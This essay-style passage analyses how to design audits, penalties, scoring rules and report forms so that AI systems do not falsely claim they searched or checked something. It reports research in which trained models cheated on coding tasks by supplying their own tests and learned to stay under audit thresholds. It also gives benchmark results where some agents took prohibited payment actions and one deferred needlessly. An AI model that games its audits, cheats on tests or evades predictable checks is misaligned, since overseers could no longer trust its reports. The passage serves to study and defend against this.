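With g = 1, q = 0.05 and d = 0.8, L must be at least 25. If the auditor examines only 1% of claims, L must be at least 125.

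The formula assumes that the system can't tell when an audit is coming. If it can, q is effectively zero whenever it knows there won't be one, and no penalty is large enough. An audit rule that depends on the report's contents can reveal when an audit is coming. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses audits of a model's statements about which factors influenced its answer. If auditors check factors in proportion to their stated importance, a report that claims no important factors is never audited. An auditor who picks reports by their number of findings would also never check an empty one, so empty reports need a fixed chance of audit.

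The developer must also be able to apply a penalty that large. An outside contractor can leave without paying, so *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced AI training, requires a deposit that covers the training cost a contractor would avoid by cheating and whatever else it would gain. In training, the obstacle is technical. Many methods rescale each answer's reward by subtracting the average for a group of answers to the same question and dividing by the spread. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a group of 16, no answer's rescaled reward can fall below −3.75, whatever the penalty. If one answer gets an enormous penalty, the other 15 end up near +0.25, including any cheating answers that the audit missed.

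Rare audits with huge penalties are therefore less effective in training than the formula implies. Wang and colleagues held the expected penalty fixed while varying how often they audited. Frequent audits with small penalties improved the trained models' answers more than rare audits with large ones, which were barely better than no audits.

The two teams disagree about which answers to audit. Wang and colleagues found random audits as effective, per audit, as ones aimed at suspicious answers, and saw an early sign that models were learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. Li and colleagues trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own tests. Auditing a third of the passing answers in randomly chosen groups left cheating at 36% to 52% of all answers late in training. The same budget and penalty brought cheating close to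 zero when they started with the groups in which the fewest answers passed, because an undetected cheat gains the most in those groups. That rule depends on the whole group's results, which a single answer can't control, so it is probably harder to game than a rule based on an answer's content.

Li and colleagues also found that treating a caught cheat like an ordinary failure is too lenient. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, scoring the cheats as failures makes all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. They gave a pass 3.5 points, a failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5, which turned the push towards cheating into an equal push away from it. A false "none found" should likewise score below an honest "did not look".

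The hardest condition to meet is that the audit can tell an honest miss from a search that never happened. If honest work fails the audit with probability f, the condition becomes

q × (d − f) × L ≥ g

*OVIG* likewise requires the chance of detecting a cheat to exceed the chance of rejecting honest work. Suppose the auditor reads all fifty reports and penalises the system if any of them mentions the valve. A system that skipped the search fails 30% of the time, because the rest of the time no report mentions the valve. A system that searched carefully fails 6% of the time. The gap is 0.24, so L must be at least 83. If the auditor first plants a mention in the audited reports, the failure rates rise to 100% and 20%, and the minimum L falls back to 25.

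Careful systems are still penalized for honest misses this way. A query log kept by the search software prevents most of these penalties because it shows whether the search took place. A log written by the system itself would also need checking.

### Paying for a probability, or paying later

A developer can instead ask for the probability that the system missed something, and score it in the audited cases with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Without a search, the best report is 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A careful search lowers the expected score to 0.055, because the system either finds the mention or can report about 8%. At a 5% audit rate, the search is worthwhile for the system if the penalty for a Brier score of 1 is at least 129 points.

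If a system is scored only on whether its claims are true, nobody has to work out whether it missed something despite searching or didn't search properly, and a system that didn't search has no reason to hide it. But the stakes are higher, the auditor has to establish the truth each time, and the system could improve its record by adding easy claims of absence, such as that no report mentions a volcano.

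For a forecast, graders can withhold the reward until the outcome is known, so that nobody can earn it in 2026 just by making a convincing case about Norland's air in 2030. But by June 2031 the model that wrote the forecast will probably be out of use, and its score can only help to train a successor. A human contractor would want compensation for waiting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 100 points paid four and a half years late are worth 65 today, so the developer would have to offer 154 to make up for the delay. Giving part of the reward when the 2027 reading arrives shortens the wait, but it rewards accuracy about 2027, which is only a partial guide to accuracy about 2030.

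### Acting on an unchecked claim

People often have to act on a claim before anyone has checked it. Suppose a plant manager reads that no report mentions a faulty valve, with an 8% chance that the search missed one. Restarting the machine gains 10 if the valve is sound and loses 200 if it is faulty. Restarting at once is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 200 = −6.8 on average, and leaving the machine off is worth 0. If reading the reports would settle the question and costs 3, reading them first is worth 0.92 × 10 − 3 = 6.2 on average.

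The manager should therefore seek evidence. If a bad valve cost less than 37.5, the manager should proceed, because the expected loss would be smaller than the cost of reading. If reading cost more than 9.2, the manager should defer.

AI agents often choose badly among these options. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and tools, but a fact about the situation makes the action permissible in one and prohibited in the other. In one pair, the agent has to pay a supplier $42,800, and the approver's limit is $50,000 in one task and $30,000 in the other. The test hides facts such as the limit from the agent's ordinary tools, but everything the tools still show is true. In some runs, the agent can also query an audit source that returns every hidden fact.

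The table shows five of the ten models. An agent acts wrongly on a task if it takes the prohibited action in at least one run where something is hidden.

| Model | Completes permissible tasks, nothing hidden | Acts wrongly, facts hidden | Acts wrongly, audit source available | Queries the source, then acts correctly in both tasks of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 51.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
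| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85.3% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly went ahead with the action, and GLM-4.7-Flash queried the audit source in only 1.7% of the runs where the action was prohibited. GPT-6-Luna was the most cautious but often deferred for no good reason. In one run, the audit source showed that an invoice was unpaid, and the model also had evidence that an earlier payment had been reversed, but it still stopped to ask whether the invoice belonged to the supplier. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was best at seeking and using evidence, though it acted wrongly more often than GPT-6-Luna when no source was available.

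Zhang and colleagues tested the fast versions of the GPT and Claude models, and larger models may do better. Their audit source was also unusually convenient, since one query returned everything. Even so, a developer who penalised only prohibited actions would train agents to defer every time, much as graders who penalise every error encourage hedging. Training also needs permissible tasks, with a penalty for leaving them undone.

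### A form for reporting unchecked claims

*Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a forum post, proposes that AI systems answer with exact quotations, label inferences separately from sources, and say when they found no source. When no source states a claim, a system can report the steps it took to reach that claim.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of the 50 accident reports mentions a faulty valve. |
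| Basis | Inferred from a search; no source states it. |
| Examined | Text of all 50 reports, searched on 3 December 2026 for "valve" and six related terms. Query log attached. |
| Not examined | Handwritten notes in reports 12 and 37. |
| Test of the method | The same search found 16 of 20 known faults. |
| Chance the claim is wrong | 8%, starting from 30% before the search. |
| What would settle it | Reading all 50 reports in full, about two days' work. |
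| Until then | Don't restart machines with this valve. |

The form also works for a statistic, with the counting rule under "Examined", and for a forecast, with the resolution date under "What would settle it". For a summary, "Examined" gives the number of sources read in full and how they split on the main conclusion. Any field may contain "not done", and graders should give that more credit than an entry they later find to be false.
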